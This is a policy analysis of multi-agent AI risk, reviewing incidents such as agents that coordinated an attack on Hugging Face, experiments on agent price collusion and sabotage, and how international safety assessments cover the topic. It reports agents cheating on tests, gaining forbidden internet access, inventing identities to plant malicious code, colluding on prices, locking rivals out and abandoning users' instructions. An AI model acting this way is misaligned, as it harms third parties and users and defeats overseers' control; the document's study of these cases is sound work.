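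The clearest harm was a data leak. According to Fortune (2026), Wiz found that anyone with a key visible in the website's code could read and change almost the whole database, which held about 1.5 million agents' passwords, tens of thousands of email addresses and private messages. Collin Spears of the security firm Black Duck told VKTR that two database commands would have prevented the leak. The same mistake would have exposed users' data on a website with no agents, so the leak fails the one-agent test.

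The Decoder reports another, more relevant result from Moltbook. Within a week, researchers running a controlled campaign got more than 1,000 agents in over 70 countries to visit a website they had chosen. The open network therefore let one message reach many owners' agents. But people planned the campaign, and the reported result doesn't show that the agents persuaded one another.

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) provide mixed evidence of multi-agent risk. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Mythos 5. In the most serious, an agent invented online identities to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*,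 an August 2026 article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, classes the episode as multi-agent because copies of Mythos 5 also coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other copies had created. That coordination is worth recording, but if one agent could have deceived the project without help, the worst part of the incident was a single-agent failure.

### The Hugging Face attack

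The strongest case so far is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test that they were supposed to work on separately. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, and that about 1,200 of them found one another on an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study AI risk, investigated the agents' behaviour and found that about 700 agents joined the attack, according to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

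Some of what happened did not depend on agents interacting. Individual agents looked for ways to cheat on the test, and in May one had already gained internet access it was not supposed to have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also attributes the attack to persistence on tasks that seemed impossible. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident.

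Other parts depended on the agents working as a group. OpenAI writes that agents pooled work and computing power across separate test runs, which made them far more capable than any individual agent might have been. They divided the labour, and some dropped their own tasks to collect access and information for the others. Agents also influenced each other. One noted in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, but went ahead after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Several other agents that read the board refused to take part.

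Anderson notes that agents probably had to be looking for ways to cheat before they would find the board. The agents most exposed to the group may therefore have been the ones most inclined to misbehave anyway, which makes it hard to judge how strongly their peers influenced them. Rerunning the same tests with the board blocked would be the cleanest way to separate peer influence from existing inclination. The outside investigators had only about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether its safeguards worked.

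On balance, the incident partly passes the test, since a lone agent might well have cheated but would have struggled to mount an attack of this size. It is much weaker evidence about how agents from different providers interact, because every agent belonged to OpenAI and one internal model did most of the work.

### Anthropic's three main tests

Experiments allow comparisons that incidents usually don't. Anthropic's study includes tests of collusion, information sharing and conflicting instructions, which cover much of what Hammond and colleagues describe.

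Anthropic tested price competition by having three to eight AI agents sell the same product in a Bertrand game, a standard economic model in which customers buy from the cheapest seller. Each agent paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. One agent had opened by writing that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers. This is tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement or messages between them.

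A public price list can be enough to discourage sellers from undercutting each other. Suppose the wholesale price is 10 dollars, there are 100 customers, and four sellers all charge 15. Each sells 25 units and earns 125 dollars a round. A seller that drops to 14.99 gets all 100 customers and earns 499. If the others match the new price in the next round, everyone earns 124.75 from then on, so the seller gains 374 dollars once and loses 25 cents in every later round. If the others can match before any customer buys, the seller gains nothing. Because agents react faster than shopkeepers, they have less to gain from undercutting.

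The one-agent test needs adjusting here because a seller with no rivals is a monopolist and would also charge a high price. The useful comparison is with sellers that cannot see one another's prices. Anthropic's write-up also does not report how far above cost the prices settled, which a competition authority would want to know.

Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and divided the relevant facts so that no agent had them all. Suppose all four agents know the same three facts in favour of one flat, and each also knows a different fact in favour of a second. Each agent alone has three facts for the first flat and one for the second. Together they have four for the second, but the group will see this only if each agent shares its fact and the others take it into account.

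Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85 per cent of the time. Groups of the other models did so between 17 and 36 per cent of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time. Anthropic ran 400 trials for each model and included the comparison with a single agent in the design, so this is the study's cleanest evidence that a group of agents, like a human committee, can fail where its members would not.

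A companion test measured the opposite weakness, too much trust. One agent chose between options, such as two routes, using reports from four scripted informants, one of which sometimes lied. The agent received no warning, but it could notice that the liar's reports contradicted the others. Even when the lies were frequent, Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the weakest models fell to about 62 per cent. Making agents more trusting would improve their results in the first test but worsen them in the second. The companion test also takes few resources, because it needs only one real agent and some prewritten messages.

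**Conflicting goals.** Anthropic told three copies of the same model to translate one piece of software, each into a different programming language. None knew at the start that the others existed. Over four hours, the agents treated one another's changes as deliberate obstruction. They locked one another out of accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and disguised code as a rival's.

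Anthropic ran 120 trials per model and recorded how each conflict ended. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out. With the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most conflicts ended by force or were never settled. Some Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which programming language ran fastest, and the losers abandoned their own users' instructions. Abandoning instructions to reach a truce may be better than sabotaging other agents, but users might reasonably want to be consulted first.

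These percentages can't predict how often agents will come into conflict, because Anthropic created the conflict by giving them incompatible instructions, and the agents had enough access to lock one another out. The trials show how a conflict develops after it has begun. Anthropic says that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the test, but doesn't describe what happened. Telling a minister that 98 per cent of conflicts end peacefully would be as misleading as saying that agents habitually sabotage each other.

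The groups in these tests also consisted of copies of one model, which tend to make the same choice at the same time. In an early version of another experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a software project the same name. In a test with limited computing capacity, agents with no other way to coordinate submitted 2.4 million job requests in one run, of which the system accepted 117. Anthropic expects real-world agents to vary more, since they will have different histories and makers. That would probably reduce the sudden pile-ups, but it is less clear whether it would also reduce price collusion, since agents from different makers could still read the same public list.

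Developers can change some of this behaviour through training. Anderson describes a test in which Claude models running competing vending businesses lied and formed cartels. Anthropic traced this to particular kinds of training, and the behaviour disappeared in a later model trained without them. Good or bad behaviour in one model is therefore a poor guide to how the next will behave.

### Two older numbers

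In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a brief for the Quebec research institute Mila, Nugteren cites an older result from a 2024 paper by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt. They combined two models that were safe separately, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B. Together the models produced vulnerable software in 43 per cent of cases, compared with under 3 per cent when they worked separately. Nugteren discusses this alongside the 2010 Flash Crash, in which automated traders briefly sent US share prices tumbling.

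The comparison is well designed for its purpose, because it measures the models both together and apart. But the paper shows what an adversary can do by deliberately dividing a job between two safe models, so it isn't evidence that agents which happen to meet will write bad code. Both models are also long out of date, so the figure of 43 per cent is only of historical interest.

Nugteren reports that Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how well AI could identify which agent in a group had caused a task to fail, and at which step. The best method named the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the right step only 14.2 per cent of the time. Human experts also found it hard, needing over 30 hours and several rounds of discussion to label the records and marking between 15 and 30 per cent of cases as uncertain. Newer models may do better, but the result still matters for anyone writing rules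 on liability or reporting, because these investigators had complete records and a company usually has only its own.

### What incident databases record

Officials who want to know how common a problem is often turn to incident databases. The most influential definition of an AI incident comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that develops shared policy standards. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes an incident as an event in which "one or more AI systems" cause certain kinds of harm, directly or not, because of how people built or used them or because they malfunctioned. These include injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a "hazard". The phrase "one or more" means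 that harm from interacting systems clearly counts.

The reporting form gives interaction less prominence. Reporters can state in item 24 of 29 whether the incident is linked to the interaction of multiple AI systems, and add a short explanation. But only seven items are mandatory, including the title, description, severity and type of harm, and item 24 isn't one of them. If it is left blank, that may mean that there was no interaction, that the reporter didn't know, or that they didn't get that far in the form. Making the item mandatory, with "unknown" as a possible answer, would take reporters very little extra effort.

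The OECD also runs a monitor that collects incidents from the news. Its entry on the July attack, *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026), describes the coordination in an AI-generated summary, but its categories are the usual ones, such as industry, type of harm and affected parties. Because no category records that the agents worked together, a researcher who filtered by category would miss the feature that made the incident unusual.

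The AI Incident Database has a similar gap. It sorts incidents using a list of risks drawn up at MIT, and its copy has 23 categories, none of them for multi-agent risks. Of the 261 incidents it places under failures and limitations of AI systems, 253 fall into "lack of capability or robustness". MIT has since expanded its list to 24 categories, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, and a presentation hosted by NIST, the US standards agency, shows a category called "Multi-agent risks". The older list can't show that multi-agent incidents never happen, because it has no category for them.

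The counts are unreliable in other ways. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes a project in which a language model sorted 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database. The project's organisers call the patterns indicative and warn that people submit reports voluntarily, that the reports vary in quality, and that nobody has yet systematically validated the sorting.

Databases can also make a rare event look common. The Hugging Face attack has its own entry in the OECD monitor and also appears in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), an entry about a separate episode in which OpenAI's agents used a German website as a message board. The deletion by Kiro is in both the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) lists at least two outages and attributes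 them to Kiro, although The Decoder's summary links the second to a different Amazon tool and Amazon acknowledges only one outage. A campaigner who adds up entries could therefore present a handful of events as a trend.

The monitor's summaries can also repeat a company's marketing. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agents on Moltbook Cause Security and Social Harms* (2026) describes over 100,000 autonomous agents interacting without human oversight, which is hard to reconcile with Wiz's findings. Each entry carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views, so citing one as the organisation's judgement would be a mistake.

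Incidents are probably also undercounted, because companies can keep them private. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had reported it. Databases built on news reports would have missed it until the Reuters story.

### What sceptics conclude

A sceptic could conclude that the serious incidents have familiar causes. Kiro had too much access, Moltbook left its database open, and OpenAI ran a powerful model with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's own analysis partly supports this view. The company estimates that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and controls from its ordinary ChatGPT product could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure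 in the same kind of test. Both measures apply to individual agents, so if they are enough, a regulator should require them first and address interaction between agents later.

The main reply is that OpenAI developed some of its monitoring with hindsight, so its estimate may be too favourable. Anderson adds that a group can acquire abilities or goals that tests of its members would not reveal, and he thinks developers are likely to increasingly train agents to work together. That forecast is reasonable, given that OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training agents to cooperate. He also concedes that Anthropic's search for software flaws showed similar results per token for groups and for separate agents.

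Sceptics have the stronger argument about cross-provider interaction. Moltbook is the most prominent case of agents from many owners meeting in the open, and its clearest harm had nothing to do with their interaction. Sceptics have a weaker case against the risk inside a single company, where the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's experiments both show groups behaving in ways that a test of one agent would have missed. In laboratory tests, Mythos 5 did far better than older models at sharing facts and ending conflicts, so some failures may fade as models improve. There is less reason to expect price collusion to fade, because it serves the agents' goals.

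### What a convincing incident report would contain

Much of the missing evidence is in private records. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that existing reporting relies largely on public information, which leaves out an agent's reasoning and browser history. Those records can be sensitive, so a full report might have to go to a regulator or a trusted investigator, with a shorter version for the public.

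Suppose that at the port in the earlier examples, four shipping companies' agents spend a night cancelling and rebooking the same berths, and two ships miss their slots. A full investigation would record which model each agent ran on, its instructions and what it could do without approval. Investigators would put all four companies' logs on a common clock to show which cancellation came first and what followed. Then they would replay the night with one agent facing a booking system that did not react, and again with all four agents but a delay between their moves. If the repeated cancelling appeared only when the agents could respond to one another quickly, the port would know that interaction mattered and could try adding a delay.

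The report would also give the number of nights the four agents had shared the system without trouble. Accounts of incidents often omit this kind of figure. UK AISI's account includes one, and "ten runs out of 122" is far more informative than "an agent attacked a real organisation". Investigators would state the cost of the missed slots, include any company's disagreement with their findings, and link to other reports of the same night so that nobody counts the incident twice. The Gradient Institute recommends combining simulations with data from real use and staged tests, since each can expose errors in the others.

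Someone independent should check the result. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the worst cases in depth, ideally with outside researchers doing or at least reviewing the work. The Hugging Face investigation came fairly close to this, and the investigators took no payment from OpenAI. But OpenAI owned all the agents and could hand over the transcripts itself. At the port, four competitors would have to open their records to the same investigator, and Nugteren notes that under the EU's AI Act each provider would report only what appears in its own logs.

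## International scientific assessments of AI

Few ministers will read incident investigations or experimental papers, but their officials are more likely to read a scientific assessment. In 2026, the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's preliminary report both covered interacting agents briefly and cited Hammond and colleagues.

### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, has chaired the *International AI Safety Report* since governments initiated it at the Bletchley Park summit. An interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, 2024), came first. In a foreword, the British government hoped that it would be a "catalyst" for research and policy. The first full edition (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) followed in January 2025, and the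 second in February 2026.

Staff of the UK AI Security Institute and of Mila in Quebec run the secretariat. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues formed a writing team of over 30 people, with two lead writers and a separate lead for some chapters. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. The team then sent a combined draft to experts nominated by governments, to senior researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and to companies and civil society organisations. The writers used the comments they thought appropriate.

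The nominated experts give only technical feedback, and the writers have full discretion over the text. At the UN's climate panel, by contrast, member governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. A researcher with a finding on interacting agents therefore has to convince a few writers rather than 30 governments. The disadvantage is that no government has endorsed the result, and a notice near the front says that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

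Bengio and colleagues do not recommend policies, so most sections of their report end by describing difficult decisions for policymakers. In the passage on agents, they write that it will be difficult to decide who is liable for harm, particularly when several agents are involved and it is hard to tell when and how the failure happened. They don't propose an answer, but an official could turn the problem into a research project or a consultation question.

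They sometimes depart from this restraint. In the section on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, they write that developers should not release such models without evaluating the risks. The section that covers agents has no comparable sentence about testing agents together.

### How an outside researcher can get a finding in

The published description of the process includes no open call for evidence, so a researcher cannot submit a finding as one might to a parliamentary inquiry. The most obvious way to contribute is to publish. The 2026 edition draws on research from before December 2025, including work that had not appeared in a journal, such as the report by Hammond and colleagues.

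Suppose a researcher showed in January 2026 that shipping companies' booking agents get stuck cancelling and rebooking berths. The finding would have missed the February edition and, if the next one keeps to the same timetable, would reach readers in early 2027. Advisers to the chair worked on the outline stage of the 2026 edition from February to July 2025, so someone who wanted a whole section on a new subject would probably have needed to argue for it by then.

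Specialists can also comment on drafts if the team invites them. Bengio and colleagues thank Lewis Hammond, Alan Chan and Chandler Smith, who all co-wrote the 2025 multi-agent report, as informal reviewers. They also thank Allan Dafoe, whose earlier paper on cooperative AI the multi-agent report built on. Vincent Conitzer and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, two more of the multi-agent report's 44 authors, had larger roles in the assessment, Conitzer as a senior adviser and Kasirzadeh as a member of the writing group.

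Researchers without such contacts can work through an organisation or a government. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Gradient Institute were among the companies and civil society groups that reviewed the 2026 edition. An Australian researcher could have approached Liming Zhu of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, who was on the panel that advised Bengio and colleagues.

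It is hard to say how much any of this influenced the text. The Gradient Institute reviewed the draft, and the writers cite only a 2025 paper by its staff for the claim that agents built on the same model may fail together. But so little work exists on the subject that the writers might well have found the paper anyway. A sceptic could worry that a small circle of researchers has put its own report into an official assessment, but if those researchers pressed for more coverage, they had only modest success.

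### What the editions contain

The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared a few weeks before Hammond and colleagues published "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI", so it could not draw on their work. It had no section on interacting agents. The closest section, on market concentration and single points of failure, covered the danger of many organisations relying on the same few models.

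The team issued two shorter updates in October and November 2025. One covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and the other covered technical safeguards and risk management. Neither was mainly about interacting agents.

The February 2026 edition was the first published after the multi-agent report. Bengio and colleagues discuss interacting agents mainly in the "Reliability challenges" section of chapter 2, which covers risks. The subject has its own subheading there and one paragraph of about 125 words.

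| Subject in the 2026 edition | Place | Approximate space |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control (AI systems operating outside anyone's control) | Own section | 8 pages |
| Cyberattacks | Own section | 7 pages |
| Biological and chemical risks | Own section | 7 pages |
| Reliability of AI systems in general | Own section | 5 pages |
| Interacting agents | Subheading in the reliability section | One paragraph, one row of a table and some scattered sentences |

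The discussion begins with the 2025 report's categories of miscoordination, conflict and "undesired collusion". Its main paragraph explains that an error can spread from one agent to the next, and that agents with the same underlying model or tools may fail in the same way. It also states that evidence from deployed systems "remains limited", but that the risks "may grow as multi-agent systems become more common".

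The report cites Hammond and colleagues five times in its reliability section and once in a section on societal resilience, which covers how societies absorb and recover from harm. The resilience section makes the broader point that risks may arise unpredictably when AI systems interact with users, institutions and one another. The three-page executive summary warns that agents act autonomously and may cause harm before people can intervene, but it does not mention agents affecting other agents, so a minister who read only the summary would not come across the subject.

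Some of the supporting studies are textbooks and papers on multi-agent systems from the 1990s and 2000s, and others are more recent. In a 2024 experiment by Piatti and colleagues, language-model agents shared a limited resource, such as a stock of fish, and most groups used it up. This is the table's only example of a failure between agents. Lee and Tiwari's 2024 study of malicious instructions that pass from one agent to another supports the point about spreading errors.

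The paragraph contains no measurements. It cites Zhang and colleagues but omits their result, which was that their best method for finding the agent responsible for a failure was right only about half the time. An official would have learned more about the difficulty of assigning liability from that figure than from the general statement that the problem is hard. By contrast, the summary of cyber risk reports that an AI agent identified 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software during a competition.

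### Whether "reliability" is the right place

An official following up the paragraph would first read the section around it, where Bengio and colleagues define reliability as the extent to which an AI system functions as its developer or user intends. Miscoordination is clearly a failure of reliability by this definition. If two hospital robots block a corridor, for example, neither the developer nor the hospital intended it.

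Conflict and collusion fit much less well. The two restaurant assistants that book every table are doing what their users asked, and so are two shops' pricing agents that keep kettle prices high. By the section's definition, all four agents are reliable. A developer who followed its advice on reducing faults, for example by training the agents on difficult inputs or testing them in a restricted environment, could make them better at the behaviour that causes the harm. This may be why the table of reliability problems lists miscoordination and conflict between agents but not collusion.

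The glossary defines collusion as "secret cooperation between multiple actors", typically to the detriment of others, whereas Hammond and colleagues require only that the cooperation be unwanted. The difference affects the cases that worry competition authorities most. The agents in Anthropic's pricing experiment that relied on a public list kept nothing secret, so an official using the glossary could reasonably conclude that they had not colluded.

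The risks of interacting agents would have fit better in the same chapter's part on systemic risks. Bengio and colleagues use that term for risks that result from the widespread use of highly capable AI across society and the economy, and they note that the EU's AI Act uses it differently. In 2026 the category covered only jobs and human autonomy, but a market full of pricing agents, or a set of hospitals whose scheduling agents all fail on the same day, would also fit the definition. Chapter 3 has a short passage on the dependence of many sectors on a few models, but it presents this as a challenge for institutions, and a reader looking for the risks of agents would probably not find it there.

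### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

Bengio also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. The panel released its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. It runs to 59 pages, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*. The report's single sentence on interacting agents names the same three failures as the 2026 safety report and cites the same source, Hammond and colleagues. Because the two assessments share a chair and a source for these categories, finding the point in both is only slightly stronger evidence than finding it in one.

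Governments received the findings a few days later, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Dialogue lets 193 member states, companies, academics and social organisations speak on an equal footing, according to Fudan University. Participants discussed the panel's findings in four thematic clusters, according to ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. UN Secretary-General António Guterres highlighted the speed of AI development, the concentration of power over AI, and the persuasiveness of AI-enabled falsehoods. IISD, a think tank that reports on international meetings, emphasised the panel's warning that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities. That warning covers interacting agents only as part of AI in general. The panel gave interacting agents one sentence in 59 pages, so delegates had little reason to discuss them specifically.

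Outsiders may find the UN process easier to influence from now on. According to Mila, the panel is still building its evidence base through consultations and contact with scientists. Its next annual report will inform the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, so researchers who want more than a sentence on interacting agents can work towards that date. They would have much better material than in early 2026, but they could not include escalation between armed forces because the panel's mandate is non-military.

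### Thin evidence or late attention

The evidence may have justified only one paragraph in the safety report. The strongest cases had not yet happened or been published when the writers stopped collecting research. Moltbook attracted attention in early 2026, Anthropic's experiments with groups of agents came out later that year, and the attack on Hugging Face took place in July. In 2025, agents could reliably finish only some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. That limit is long out of date, but it meant agents then had little ability to bargain with or sabotage one another over days.

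The treatment of loss of control makes this defence less convincing. Bengio and colleagues give it eight pages, although they write that current systems lack the capabilities to cause it and that experts disagree about whether it is plausible. They say they concentrate on emerging risks because policymakers face the hardest choices where scientific understanding is most limited. By that reasoning, the lack of evidence about interacting agents is a reason to discuss them at greater length.

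The report could be defended for giving loss of control more attention than interactions between agents, because some experts think loss of control might end in human extinction, whereas a price spiral between two shops would not. There is also much more research on loss of control to summarise. These are good reasons in everyday cases such as kettle sales and restaurant bookings, but weaker ones for military escalation, which could be catastrophic. Hammond and colleagues include military escalation, but the reliability section does not mention it.

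The shortage of evidence also comes partly from the report's scope, which is general-purpose AI. The long record of automated traders and price-setters therefore counts mainly as background. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether research on older multi-agent systems applies to agents that use language models. That caution is reasonable, because language models, unlike trading programs, can negotiate in words. But feedback between fast automated systems does not depend on language. The report cites a study of the 2010 Flash Crash only to support a remark that agents may be deployed in settings such as financial services.

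Reid and colleagues offer limited evidence that the assessments lag behind deployment. They write that organisations are rapidly deploying agents, and that these will increasingly meet the agents of partners, customers and suppliers. Most of that is a forecast, and the same study describes how rare deliberate connections still were, so it does not show that the safety report was out of date when it appeared. The delay is easier to show for later events. The Hugging Face attack happened five months after the report was published, and readers who rely on the yearly edition may wait until 2027 for an account of it.

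Keeping the coverage of interacting agents short was broadly defensible in February 2026, but placing it under reliability was harder to justify. That placement treats a relationship between agents as a fault in one of them, and more evidence would not fix this. The argument for brevity has also weakened since then, at least for agents inside a single company, where there are now a serious incident and several controlled experiments to assess. For agents from different providers, a short section on how little is known would still be accurate.

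### What an assessment can lead to without recommending anything

An assessment that makes no recommendations can still influence people who do. The UN panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, but at the launch of its report Guterres, who is not bound by that rule, told governments "do not wait" and promised proposals to help countries build the capacity to deal with AI (United Nations, 2026). A scientific finding can therefore become a political demand within a day if someone prominent calls for action on it. Nobody seems to have done this for interacting agents in Geneva.

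Other documents build on the assessments. The first Singapore Consensus, a 2025 list of research priorities for AI safety, took the January 2025 edition as its starting point, and the 2026 edition cites the Singapore document in turn. Australia's industry department published a short summary of the 2026 edition. Its example of a malfunction is an AI system that gives misleading information. This is a fair summary of the reliability section, but interacting agents get only one paragraph in that section and were unlikely to be included in a short summary.

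Governments can also influence the assessment. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources had already presented the Gradient Institute's 2025 work on multi-agent risks as part of the government's effort to make AI safer when the safety report cited the institute's paper in February 2026. The larger study by Reid and colleagues came out in August. Because the government was interested in the subject before the assessment covered it, the order of publication alone doesn't show that the assessment led to the August study.

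The safety report states that evidence is limited, which an official can cite when asking for a budget to test agents together. The statement is a better argument for research than for regulation, because a company that opposes a new rule can cite it against the rule.

Rules may eventually improve the assessments too. More than two dozen companies had signed the EU's Code of Practice by December 2025, and signatories commit to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the EU's AI Office. Bengio and colleagues think such reports may strengthen the evidence that societies use to prepare. The reports would help in assessing interacting agents only if they record which other agents were involved and the AI Office shares enough of them for the writers of a later edition to use.

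## Safety institutes, national guidance and written submissions

Officials often don't need a new law to gather better evidence on interacting agents than the scientific assessments offer. A ministry can pay for a study, a standards agency can ask the public for information, and a safety institute can run tests or write guidance. Public bodies in Australia, Singapore and the United States took several of these steps on multi-agent systems in 2025 and 2026, though none of the results require companies to act.

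### Ways in without a law

A *commissioned report* gives researchers the most control over the wording. Officials choose the subject and pay, the researchers write the analysis, and the government publishes it where businesses will see it. But researchers usually have to convince an official beforehand that the subject is worth the money.

In a *request for information*, an agency publishes questions and a deadline, and anyone can reply. A small organisation can write a reply in a few days. If the agency posts the replies online, other governments and rival companies can read them. However, the agency chooses the questions and can easily set aside a reply about something it did not ask.

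*Workshops* let officials ask a researcher what a term means before using it in a document. The Brookings Institution's *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* describes an October 2025 workshop where over 40 experts from government, academia, civil society and industry discussed how to test agents. Attending usually requires an invitation, and it is hard to show afterwards who persuaded whom.

*Joint testing* produces measurements, which are harder to dismiss than opinions. In 2025, members of the international network of AI safety institutes jointly tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks. The tests examined agents individually, so they were more useful as practice in running shared tests than as evidence of how agents affect one another.

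Through *staff exchange*, specialists bring their knowledge with them when they move between organisations. Elham Tabassi, for example, worked on AI risk guidance at NIST, the US standards agency, before she moved to Brookings, and in 2026 she commented on drafts of a memo about governing multi-agent systems. A specialist inside an agency can notice when a draft omits a subject. Outsiders can rarely see this happen, so staff exchange is the hardest route to scrutinise.

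### Australia's two reports

The Australian work began with the easiest case, in which one organisation runs several agents and controls them all. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) examined this case in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, for the Gradient Institute with support from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. In one of their examples, a company's personnel agent processes new employees while other agents set up computer access and payroll.

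They describe six ways in which such a group can fail, all of which could affect one new employee. Suppose a contract gives the start date as 3/5, meaning 3 May, and the personnel agent records 5 March. The error *cascades* if the IT and payroll agents act on it. If all three agents run on the same model, they may all misread the date in the same way (*monoculture collapse*). The payroll agent might notice something odd but accept the date because the other two agree (*conformity bias*). The IT agent might wrongly assume that the payroll agent has read the contract, a failure of *theory of mind*, the ability to judge what others know. *Communication* fails if a correction gets lost, or if two agents keep asking each other to confirm. The agents have *mixed motives* if the company judges the IT agent on speed and the payroll agent on avoiding corrections, so each can do well on its own measure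 while the employee waits to be paid.

Reid and colleagues limited themselves to finding such failures and analysing how likely they are. They proposed no remedies, because the right remedy depends on the company. They advised starting with simulations and exposing agents to real consequences in stages. They concentrated on unreliable agents rather than deceptive ones, judging that most risks to organisations came from a lack of ability. That was a fair judgement in July 2025, but a year later the agents that attacked Hugging Face did harm because they were capable.

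The 2025 report left agents from different organisations to future work, which the department then funded. In the August 2026 follow-up, Reid and colleagues define three tiers by the least governance shared by any two interacting agents. The two agents may be governed by one organisation, be bound by rules that several organisations have agreed, or have no shared governance.

Under *singular governance*, an organisation can trust an agent because it knows where the agent came from, but a group of such agents can still go wrong. The department's summary describes an experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent invented a contact list, and another created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts. The rest concluded that the list had existed and become corrupted. They put all their effort into recovering it, although people repeatedly told them that it had never existed.

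Under *federated governance*, trust comes from agreed rules. Reid and colleagues imagine a buyer that authorises its purchasing agent to spend 20,000 dollars, then corrects the limit to 10,000 partway through several days of negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The buyer could have prevented this by making the agent check again before committing, and the marketplace could have allowed a cooling-off period.

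In *open environments*, Reid and colleagues advise treating every unknown agent as a possible attacker. They cite a study of Moltbook that counted 506 attempts to plant instructions for other agents in posts over 72 hours. They also describe the Sybil attack, in which one agent registers many identities that vouch for one another. An organisation can restrict what its agent may do so that unknown agents have little to exploit. Or it can let a more capable agent deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards, although much of the infrastructure for checking this does not exist yet.

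Reid and colleagues say that an organisation enters a tier through its own decisions about deployment, regardless of how capable its agents are. This is less true of customer service, where customers' own agents can bring a company into the open tier without the company deciding to enter it.

### One risk and its controls

The 2026 study lists possible controls for each failure. Price collusion is the most instructive example because the companies best placed to stop it also profit from it.

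Suppose four shops sell kettles through agents in an online marketplace whose terms forbid collusion. The agents could coordinate prices by agreeing on them in messages, by matching one another's public prices, or by hiding signals in harmless-looking text or the timing of their bids. Reid and colleagues suggest controls for the shops, for the agreement that binds them, and for the marketplace's systems.

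| Who acts | Control | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Each shop | Allow only fixed message formats, with no free text | Agents can still match public prices |
| Each shop | Review the agent's messages and written reasoning | Training an agent against this check may teach it to hide its reasoning |
| Each shop | Tell the agent in a test that nobody is monitoring it, and see whether it behaves differently | The agent may behave the same way and still keep prices high |
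| The marketplace's agreement | Make every shop apply these controls and share its records | Somebody has to check that the shops comply |
| The marketplace's systems | Watch for prices that move together, and suspend the agents involved | Honest sellers' prices also move together when wholesale costs change |

False alarms could be a serious problem. Suppose the marketplace watches 1,000 products and sellers collude on 10 of them. If the monitoring catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990, it raises about 59 alarms, of which 9 are correct. Automatic suspension would then mostly punish honest sellers, so somebody should check the agents' records first. The marketplace may also be reluctant to act against collusion, because higher prices can raise its income if it takes a percentage of each sale.

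### What markets and voluntary standards leave undone

Reid and colleagues expect voluntary restraint to fail in several cases, including collusion and the use of shared resources. When companies draw on the same reservoir or pool of computing credits, those that limit their use lose out to those that don't.

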